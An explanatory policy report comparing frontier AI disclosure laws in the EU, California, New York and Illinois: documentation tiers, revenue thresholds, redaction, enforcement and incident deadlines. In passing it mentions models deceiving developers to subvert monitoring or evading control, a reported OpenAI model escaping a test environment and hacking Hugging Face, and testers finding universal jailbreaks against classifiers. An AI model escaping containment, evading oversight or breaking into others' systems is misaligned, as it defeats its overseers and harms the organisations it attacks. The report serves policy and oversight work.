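# Mandatory Disclosure for Frontier AI Developers: Documentation Tiers, Size Thresholds, Group Responsibility and Exchange Between Regulators

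## What disclosure rules for frontier AI are and where they apply

Mandatory disclosure rules for frontier AI are laws that require the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models to document how they assess and limit severe risks, and to publish those documents or file them with a public authority. As of December 2026, four such laws exist: the European Union's AI Act and statutes in California, New York and Illinois. All four apply to only a small group of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The three state statutes mainly require companies to disclose information, and none requires a regulator to approve a model before its release.

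Governments want the information because developers know far more about their models than outsiders can. A customer can question a model once it is on sale, but cannot find out how much computing power went into it, what the developer's staff saw when they tested it before release, or what it did while only employees had access. Some serious events might leave no outward trace. All three states treat it as a reportable incident when a model deceives its own developer to subvert monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. If that happens inside a company's own network, the public will probably learn of it only if the company tells someone.

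In the findings at the head of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislators acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but objected that not all developers reported in a consistent and sufficient way. New York's legislators repeated this complaint almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and concluded that disclosure had to be mandatory and standardised. The stated problem is therefore inconsistency as well as secrecy. Readers can compare two companies' test results only if both companies have disclosed them and answered the same questions.

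### The basic terms

Most of the legal vocabulary depends on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in making a model. Engineers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations). Ten thousand chips that each carry out 10^15 operations a second would reach 10^26, the figure in the state laws, after about 116 days. The similar abbreviation FLOPS often means operations per second, which measures a chip's speed, and even careful policy work confuses the two. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals for frontier AI by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the legal threshold as a rate, although the statutes define it as a total.

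A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training compute exceeds the legal threshold. The state laws count the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in its first run and 2 × 10^25 afterwards exceeds the threshold, although neither stage does so alone. The EU threshold is ten times lower. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, can also exempt a model above that threshold or designate one below it, according to a comparison of the four laws by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

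A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or has begun to. A company becomes one when it starts a 10^26-operation training run, even if it has nothing to sell yet, and it remains one if it uses the finished model only internally. A company that rents access to another company's model to build a chatbot is not a frontier developer. These definitions may change, because the California Department of Technology is responsible for recommending updates that keep "frontier developer" limited to companies at the frontier, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

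A safety framework, which the state laws call a "frontier AI framework", is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. A typical passage might commit the company to hold back any model that can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon until specified safeguards are working. The American laws cover a narrow set of risks. "Catastrophic risk" there means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things:

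- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The EU's Code of Practice, a document that developers can sign and follow in order to comply with the AI Act, adds harmful manipulation.

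A model report covers a single model at the time of its release. In all three states, the "system card" that a company posts with a new chatbot, including summaries of its risk tests, can serve as the report. Signatories of the EU code send a fuller report to the AI Office. State law doesn't require a report on a model that the developer offers to no one outside the company, because the duty arises only on deployment.

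### Four design questions

Anyone drafting such a law has to decide what developers must disclose and to whom, which developers the duty covers, which company in a corporate group is responsible, and whether a regulator may share what it receives. Answers to two of these questions use the word "tier", with a different meaning in each.

Documentation tiers are sets of documents that differ in how detailed they are and who can read them. In California, a large developer must publish its safety framework, but it may redact passages to protect trade secrets or security if it keeps them on file for five years. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months. Illinois also requires an auditor, who can see the unredacted versions, though the developer may allow them to be read only on its premises.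 EU law requires a further set of documents for businesses that build products on the model.

California, New York and Illinois each have two coverage tiers, or classes of developers: all frontier developers, and the "large" ones, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with $40 million in revenue that trains a model above the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents and publish a basic model report, with details such as release date, languages and intended uses. It does not need a safety framework, and its model report need not summarise any risk assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists risk summaries among the contents of every frontier developer's report, which would mean the start-up had to disclose its test results, but the statute requires these summaries only from large developers.

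The company that trains a model may be the subsidiary of a much richer one. The state laws count the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner. The duties still fall on the "person" that trained the model. New York and Illinois also bar a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement, which must identify major owners of the business.

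California's statute allows the state to share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. It does not list foreign regulators, though the same company may be filing documents about the same model with EU regulators.

International tax reporting already addresses all four questions in one system. Multinational groups above a certain size prepare documents in tiers, the parent company usually files the report on the whole group, and tax authorities exchange those reports under treaties. The comparison with AI is an analogy, since none of the AI laws is based on the tax model, and it may fail at the points where it would be most useful.

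### How the laws came about

The first US duty to report on frontier models came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which directed the Commerce Department to make companies report their training of models above 10^26 operations, their security measures and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but later state bills also used compute thresholds, which CSIS says the order inspired. California's legislature had already passed SB 1047, which went well beyond disclosure. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, its provisions included a mandatory "kill switch", yearly third-party audits and penalties tied to the cost of training compute. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and commissioned an expert report, which appeared in June 2025 and presented transparency as a key step towards better research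 on frontier AI safety. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, which left out the kill switch, the audits and the compute-based penalties. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December and its final version on 27 March 2026, according to a law-firm alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it is the first US state AI law to require third-party audits.

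Congress has not enacted a comparable federal law. The Trump administration opposes state rules of this kind, and a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. CSIS reports that the administration's June 2026 order on advanced models set up only a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government access before release. California and New York can designate future federal rules on catastrophic risk if the incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's own or stricter. Developers may then meet the state's reporting duty by complying with the federal one. Illinois can designate federal rules only if they also require independent third-party audits substantially equivalent to its own or stricter.

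### The laws and their dates

The EU and California rules already bind developers. New York's rules and most of Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027.

| Law | Duties begin | Authority that receives filings |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules for the most advanced general-purpose models) | 2 August 2025 | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
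| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A new office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; the Attorney General also receives incident reports and redacted audit reports |

Sources give two dates for the EU because providers' duties began a year before enforcement. Providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*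 (2026) explains. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to postpone other parts of the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that this delay concerned high-risk AI systems and did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

An amendment moved the start date of New York's RAISE Act to 1 January 2027. The Act was originally set to begin ninety days after it became law, which would have meant March 2026. Accounts that predate the amendment are also wrong about which developers the law covers and the maximum fine. In 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum described a law for developers that spend over $100 million on compute, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The final text uses California's revenue test and caps fines at $3 million.

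The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027, and only its framework and annual audit requirements start later. Incident reports, quarterly summaries on internal use and model reports are all required from 2027. During 2027, a large developer's model report must therefore summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require it to have. The gap is probably small in practice, since California has required large developers to keep such a framework since January 2026.

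Some information also goes to recipients other than the authorities in the table. In the three states, developers publish their safety frameworks and model reports on their own websites, and New York's new office may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks as well. In California, developers file incident reports and internal-use summaries through a portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, and members of the public can report incidents there too. In all three states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

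These laws can apply to companies based outside the jurisdictions that passed them. The RAISE Act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in New York, and the EU rules cover models placed on the European market. A developer that releases a model worldwide can therefore fall under several of these laws and have to file separately in each place.

People hold four broad positions on the future of these rules. Some want developers to publish their safety documents so that anyone can read and criticise them. Others want developers to file more detailed documents with a regulator that has the staff and legal power to check them. A third group opposes mandates and would rely on voluntary commitments and agreements between companies and governments. A fourth wants regulators in different countries to exchange filings under binding treaties, much as tax authorities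 do with reports on multinational groups.

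## The case for publishing safety documents

Supporters of public disclosure want developers to post their main safety documents on their own websites and to file privately only what is too sensitive to post. California's SB 53 takes this approach, and CSIS sees signs of a wider consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories instead send their frameworks to the AI Office, and METR notes that they must publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

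### Why the public comes first

The fullest argument for publication is in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned from experts after he vetoed SB 1047. Under its "trust but verify" approach, the state relies on developers to explain their safety practices, because developers understand their own models best, but outsiders must be able to check the explanations. Bommasani and colleagues often prefer public disclosure to private filing because governments have limited staff, and because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice that a technology is causing harm.

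Bommasani and colleagues compare AI developers with tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, and with energy companies, which did not fully share what they had learned about the climate. In both industries, the companies already had the research that the public needed. The parallel with AI is only partial, because an AI developer may not know what its own model can do. Bommasani and colleagues accept this, writing that developers alone cannot fully understand the technology, and they also recommend legal protection for outside researchers who test models.

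Publication also allows comparison. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which the California report uses as its baseline, scored 14 developers on how much they made public. The average scores were 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for safeguards and 15 percent for the models' effects after release. Those scores predate the duties in all four laws. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis that legislators received before voting on the bill, adds that system cards vary so much in depth that one model can wrongly look safer than another.

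SB 53 does less to make companies' disclosures comparable than the report behind it recommended. Bommasani and colleagues wanted policymakers to set clear standards for what companies publish. SB 53 gives companies a list of topics to address but, according to the committee's analysis, prescribes no particular standard for how they address them.

Public documents can pressure companies to improve. If three developers publish the results of their biological-weapons tests and a fourth publishes none, customers and journalists can ask the fourth why. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to produce a "race to the top" in safety practices, provided someone also verifies the disclosures. They think disclosure would be a small burden, since companies already produce much of the information for their own use.

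The last part of the argument is that a published promise can become enforceable. In 2024, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made voluntary commitments to test their models and adopt safety protocols. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, presented the bill in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, as a way to turn those commitments into law and create a level playing field. Without a law, a company that spends months testing a model can lose customers to a rival that made the same promise and skipped the tests. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* similarly describes the statute as an attempt to turn corporate commitments into public accountability.

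The same month, Anthropic asked for a mandate of this kind in its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*. Each covered company would publish a safety framework, name a corporate officer responsible for it, and confirm before releasing a model that it had implemented the framework. It would also publish a system card with each new model and publicly certify its compliance. An attorney general could seek penalties for material violations, but the company would have 30 days to correct them. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it already published documents like these and a mandate would create less new work for it than for a competitor that published little.

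Disclosure also appeals to people who are unsure what stricter rules should contain. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules written too early may entrench methods that don't work, while delay may leave society exposed to serious risks. Published frameworks and test results give legislators evidence for later laws. On this view, SB 53 is a first step, and its supporters don't need to claim that disclosure alone makes models safe.

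### The documents SB 53 requires

The central document is the safety framework, which only large developers have to write. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of SB 53 that sets out the disclosure duties, lists ten topics on which the developer must describe its approach:

1. how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice;
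2. the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. the safeguards it applies in response to its assessments;
4. how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
5. its use of outside evaluators;
6. when it updates the framework, and how it decides that a modified model needs a new report;
7. how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering;
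8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
9. the internal governance that makes sure staff follow these procedures;
10. how it manages the risks of using its own models in-house, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight.

The thresholds and safeguards are the most important parts of the framework. A developer might write that a model crosses the biological threshold if it helps people with basic laboratory training complete tasks that they cannot complete with a search engine. The developer might promise to hold back any such model until its filters block nearly all dangerous requests in testing. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

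The second document is the model report, which is also due when a developer releases a substantially modified version of an existing model. Every frontier developer must provide basic details, including a way for people to contact the company and any general restrictions on use. A large developer's risk summaries must also cover how much outside evaluators took part and what else the company did to follow its framework. Readers can then compare what the company did with one model to the commitments it made for all its models. If a company commits in its framework to outside testing for biological risks and its report mentions no outside testers, anyone can see the omission.

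The developer has some control over when this duty applies, because it describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. A company that improves its model through many small updates could set a high threshold and publish few reports.

The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use go only to California's Office of Emergency Services. A developer can set a different reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reports that the summaries are exempt from the state's Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain them with a records request. An earlier version of the bill would have made risk assessments of internally used models public, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns.

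That was a large concession for a law based on publication. According to the committee's analysis, the most serious risks may emerge well before a model is released, and during that period the public receives no report on it. The framework has to cover internal risk, so outsiders can read how the company says it handles that risk, but not what the company found.

### How a published promise becomes binding

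A company that breaks a purely voluntary safety commitment mainly risks criticism. SB 53 requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework, and the duty to comply makes the company's policy a legal obligation. According to METR, a developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that before it releases any new model, outside experts will test whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. The company then falls behind schedule and releases a model without the tests. SB 53 doesn't require outside testing, but the company has violated the law by breaking its promise. The attorney general can sue, and the size of the penalty depends on how serious the violation is.

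The ban on false statements offers a second route. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it has followed its framework. If the company in the example announced that it had completed all the promised tests, it would commit a separate violation. Late in the bill's passage, legislators added an exception for statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

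Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions to uncover violations. Whistleblowers are probably the most useful of these, since only insiders are likely to know that a test never took place. SB 53 does not require audits, but it protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

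The maximum fine is also small, at $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, that is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the biggest companies it is a far smaller share. A fine of that size is unlikely to change a decision about releasing a major product, but the prospect of a public lawsuit over a broken safety promise might.

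### What New York adds

New York's legislature took most of its text from California's law and made some of it stricter. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" the ten topics, while the amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A company that says it considers outside evaluation for its riskier models might satisfy California. New York could reasonably expect the company to explain who does the evaluating and at what stage, though no one can test the wording before the Act takes effect in January 2027. According to CalMatters, California's bill once required "specific detail" about testing procedures, so New York has restored something close to what California dropped. A developer that works in both states will probably write one framework to satisfy the stricter wording.

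The disclosure statement that New York requires of large developers works much like a registration. It gives the company's business names, its main address and New York offices, and three contacts for official inquiries. The ownership section depends on the type of company:

- If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, it must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of the developer, and people who held such a stake in the previous five years.
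- If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it must list only owners of 50 percent or more of the developer.

The filing would therefore name an investor with a 6 percent stake in a private AI laboratory, but not one with the same stake in a listed company's AI subsidiary. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. The state publishes a list of the developers that have filed and divides the cost of running the scheme among them. A developer that fails to file, or files false information and does not correct it, can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

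The new office in the Department of Financial Services also has powers that California's Office of Emergency Services lacks. Developers must send their internal-use summaries every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule, whereas in California they can set any reasonable schedule themselves. The office can write regulations and consider further reporting or publication requirements, which would let it respond to vague frameworks without waiting for a new statute.

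New York caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation, as in California, and at $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the original limit for a first violation at $10 million.

### Trade secrets, security and redaction

Publishing safety documents can do harm. A framework that explains exactly how a company guards its model weights could help a thief, and a full account of a biological-weapons test could show a reader which steps to attempt. A detailed safety report could also reveal valuable methods to competitors.

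Bommasani and colleagues answer that industry norms are still so immature that companies can reveal more with little or no harm to these other interests. Companies can describe risks in general terms without weakening security, especially if other models have already shown the same risks. Before announcing a specific vulnerability, they can warn the people able to fix it. They can also publish facts that their competitors already know without losing much advantage. They can give commercially sensitive information to the government instead, if the government can keep it secure.

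The statutes deal with the remaining conflicts by letting companies make necessary redactions. In both California and New York, the permitted grounds include trade secrets, the company's own cybersecurity, public safety, US national security and compliance with another law. In the public version, the company must describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. Anthropic's proposal would also have let companies withhold "confidential business information", a broader category than trade secrets.

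These rules address the security objection fairly well. A company can disclose that at least two employees must approve any copying of its model weights without naming the software that enforces this requirement. It can also publish the result of a biological test and withhold the questions.

The harder problem is that the developer decides what to redact. No official has to approve a redaction. The developer must keep the full text for five years, but that clause does not require it to send anyone a copy. The attorney general could argue that a redaction was unnecessary, but would first have to suspect a problem with a passage that only the developer had seen. Some redactions would also defeat the purpose of publication. If a developer blacks out the capability threshold at which it promises to hold back a model, readers cannot tell whether it has kept the promise.

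### Promises that a developer can weaken

The legal force of a framework depends on what the developer chooses to promise, and SB 53 sets no minimum. In the committee's reading, the bill only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess, reduce and manage catastrophic risk. One company could promise to withhold a model that gives novices any measurable help with a biological weapon, while another could promise to act only when a model can guide a novice through the whole process. Both frameworks would cover the required topic, but the second promise would be much easier to keep.

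Enforcement may even discourage strong promises. A company that commits to four weeks of outside testing before every release faces a penalty if it tests for less time. A cautious lawyer will therefore prefer a commitment to "appropriate" testing, because a breach is much harder to prove.

A developer can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document, since the duty to comply covers only the framework that the statute requires. Anthropic, for example, published its SB 53 framework separately from its older voluntary safety policy. A company that breaks a promise found only in a voluntary policy has not violated its legal framework. It would still break the law if it made misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, but a later decision to drop a promise does not in itself make the promise misleading.

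Finally, a developer can rewrite its framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. The state does not have to accept the justification, and the change may weaken the framework. The deadline also allows a developer to relax a rule and release a model under the new version before publishing the change. The clause does not settle whether the old published version still binds the developer in the meantime.

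Companies have retreated from earlier promises. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reviewed the leading developers for its latest AI Safety Index. According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), the reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened previous commitments, and no company scored above a C+. The institute favours stricter regulation, so its grades deserve some caution, but anyone can check whether a commitment has changed by comparing the published policies. These changes did not necessarily break the law, because SB 53 lets developers lower their standards if they disclose the change.

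Supporters of publication can reply that outsiders noticed the retreat, and that the law now requires large developers to explain such changes. This is an improvement on private policies, which a company can change without telling anyone. But exposure restrains a company only if customers, investors or legislators react to it. If several rivals relax their standards at about the same time, each can use the others as an excuse, when comparison between them should have pushed them all to raise their standards.

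More detailed frameworks would solve only part of this problem. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail among the choices that California still has to make, and New York's office could ask for more information through regulation. Detail makes a broken promise easier to prove, but a company can describe a weak safeguard in great detail. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scores SB 53 against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and finds only partial or vague alignment. Newsom, who signed the law, said that it "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

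Some companies covered by SB 53 now support duties that would not depend on their own promises. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August 2026, after one of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI called SB 53 an "important foundation" and asked California to strengthen it. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information.

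Anthropic has also gone beyond its 2025 proposal. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has defended a draft federal bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model with inadequate safeguards. The department would rely on an independent evaluator's assessment. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger Zvi, reproduces Cimino's statement and argues that the draft is still far too weak. Wiener told a conference in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge SB 53's effects, but predicted that third-party audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

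## The case for filing with a regulator and checking the filings

Supporters of confidential filing want developers to give a public authority more detailed documents than they could safely publish, and someone outside the company to check those documents. Few of them would abolish public safety frameworks. They argue that outsiders can't test a public framework because the developer writes it, chooses what to redact and seldom has to answer follow-up questions.

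An authority can receive material that companies have good reason to redact from public documents, such as the full method of a weapons test. It can also compare companies. For example, five developers might all report a low biological risk. Four of them might have trained the model not to refuse dangerous questions before measuring what it knew, while the fifth tested the ordinary version and mostly recorded refusals. The authority could see this difference in the full test records, even if the public summaries looked alike. If a record is unclear, an authority with legal powers can demand an explanation.

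There is some evidence that outsiders with confidential access find problems that developers have missed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen out dangerous requests. The testers found "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat the safeguards across many topics, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

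The companies agreed to all of this voluntarily, so the cases are better evidence for access than for making it mandatory. A coalition of advocacy groups argued for compulsion in a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published. The coalition wrote that audits must be mandatory and independent because voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow.

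The drawback of confidential filing is that the public has to trust the authority. If an office receives an alarming file and does nothing, no journalist can point this out. Bommasani and colleagues often preferred publication because governments have few staff and unread filings protect no one. The files would also interest foreign spies. The case for filing therefore depends on the quality of the office that receives the documents.

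### What to publish and what to file

Charnock and colleagues examined this choice item by item for models that developers use in-house on sensitive work, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining the company's own systems. The public knows least about this use, and the quarterly summaries that California and New York require on it are confidential. The study's proposals fall into roughly these groups:

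| Information | What outsiders would learn | Main risk | Suggested recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the in-house model relates to the company's public ones | What safety training it probably had | Rivals learn of a new model early | Regulators and auditors first, the public after a short delay |
| Share of internal computing that in-house models use | How fast the company is automating its research | Rivals may speed up their own work | Rough summary in public, exact figures in confidence |
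| Tasks the model does and how long it works unsupervised | How far an error could spread before anyone noticed | Exposes working methods and invites criticism | Broad uses in public, details in confidence |
| Safeguards and attempts to break them | Whether the protections survive an attack | Shows attackers the weak points | General account in public, details through secure channels |
| Prohibited uses, staff access and review procedures | Whether an insider could misuse the model | Embarrasses a company with poor controls | Summary in public, details in confidence |

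The case for confidentiality is strongest for safeguards, because the details an evaluator needs are also the ones an attacker would want. It is less clear for computing. A sudden shift of computing towards in-house models would be an early sign that a company was automating its own research, so the figure is worth having. Publishing it could plausibly make rivals race, but the study does not measure this effect, and large companies may learn of such shifts through hiring and hardware orders anyway.

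Embarrassment should count for much less. Charnock and colleagues list reputational damage among the risks of disclosure, but a company with no whistleblower channel ought to be embarrassed to admit it. The worry does deserve weight in one respect, because a company that has to publish everything it finds may stop looking closely at its own practices. Filing confidentially weakens the incentive to do so.

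If developers won't disclose everything, the study gives priority to four items:

- the worrying behaviours the company watches for, and what it plans to do if it sees them;
- how far its in-house models exceed its public ones in relevant fields;
- the safeguards on in-house models;
- the share of changes to its training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and how.

The last may be the most useful, because it produces a number that a regulator can compare across companies and over time. A company would struggle to explain away a fall from 90 percent to 30 percent in a year. But the number could mislead, since an engineer who approves 200 changes in an afternoon has not really reviewed them, so the study also includes questions about methods.

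Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report whenever their use of in-house models changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. They acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify such reports without access to the models and the systems around them, and that a developer could understate its risks. They also let companies decide, for now, which details to make public. Under a filing regime, the regulator could make that decision instead.

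### What the EU requires, reader by reader

The EU has the most developed set of documentation tiers, and only one of its compulsory documents is for the general public. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content it used for training. The Commission's template asks for the main datasets and, for material scraped from the web, a list of the most heavily used domains. A newspaper can use the summary to judge whether a company probably trained on the paper's articles, but the summary has little to do with catastrophic risk.

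Businesses that build products on a model receive a second set of documents. These describe what the model can do, which uses the provider allows, what inputs and outputs it handles, how to connect it to other software and some details of its training data. They are meant to let the customer understand the model's limits and meet its own duties under the AI Act. A customer that doesn't get them can complain to the AI Office. According to Mondaq's legal analysis of the Act's enforcement, a well-supported complaint could give the office grounds for an inquiry.

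The third set, the technical documentation, stays with the provider until the AI Office or a national authority asks for it. It covers the model's design, its training process, the origin of its data, and the computing power and energy used in training. For the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, it also covers how the provider tested the model and the results. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the second and third sets unless their models fall into this class.

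Signatories of the Code of Practice that provide these advanced models must also send the AI Office their safety framework and a model report, without being asked. The report must justify the decision to release the model, with test results and a description of the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues point out that it must also describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop or evaluate other models. A provider that hasn't signed the code must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

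Under these tiers, the AI Office may know far more about a model than the people who use it. Europeans who want a developer's safety test results will often find them in documents the company publishes because of Californian law.

### The AI Office's powers and its first requests

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can require a provider to hand over its documentation and any further information needed to show compliance. If this information is insufficient, it can demand access to the model, including its source code, to carry out an evaluation. The Commission can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

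Providers that ignore a request, mislead the office or obstruct an evaluation face the Act's main fines, which are capped at 3 percent of turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the cap is €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The AI Office used the first of these powers within the month. According to Mondaq, it sent one set of requests about safety and security, independent external evaluation, and how providers monitor models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, has reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The office sent a second set to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training-content summary nor taken part in informal talks with it. It asked them for the summaries and for an explanation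 of how each company complies with EU copyright law.

Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives 24 August. The AI Office is more likely to have sent them on the earlier date, since Mätzler writes from the recipients' side and 29 August was a Saturday. The later date may come from the first public reports or from a second batch of requests.

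The legal form of the letters is also less clear than it should be. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company need not answer a simple request, but it must not mislead the Commission if it does. Mondaq describes the same rule for requests about certain AI systems, but treats requests about general-purpose models as binding. The Act's provision on fines supports this reading, because it penalises a provider that fails to comply with a request and makes no exception for simple ones. A provider that ignored the letter because of its title would be taking a considerable risk.

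The office must also be able to make good use of the answers. Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Those channels may prove as valuable as the requests, since an employee can tell the office which question to ask.

### China and South Korea

Two Asian governments also require filings, for rather different purposes. Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The assessment deals mostly with what users might be shown, including politically forbidden content. China's filing requirement therefore covers far more services than American requirements do, and has less to do with loss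 of control over a model.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the American laws. It applies safety duties to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, the threshold that the US states use. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

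### How quickly developers must report incidents

Incident reports have the tightest deadlines of any filing. The rules in Europe and the three US states differ in how long a developer has to report and in what shortens that period.

| Rules | General deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 15 days, for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 10 days after a death; 5 days after a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights; 2 days after serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
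| California SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Illinois SB 315 | Apparently 72 hours, as in New York | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

A developer should confirm Illinois's general deadline in the enacted text before relying on it. The EU periods apply to the first report, and signatories must provide more detail as they investigate.

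The EU deadlines depend on the harm that has already occurred, while the American 24-hour rule applies when harm may be imminent. If a model's cyberattack did lasting damage to a power station, a signatory would have two days to tell the AI Office. In California it would have 15 days to tell the state, unless lives were at imminent risk.

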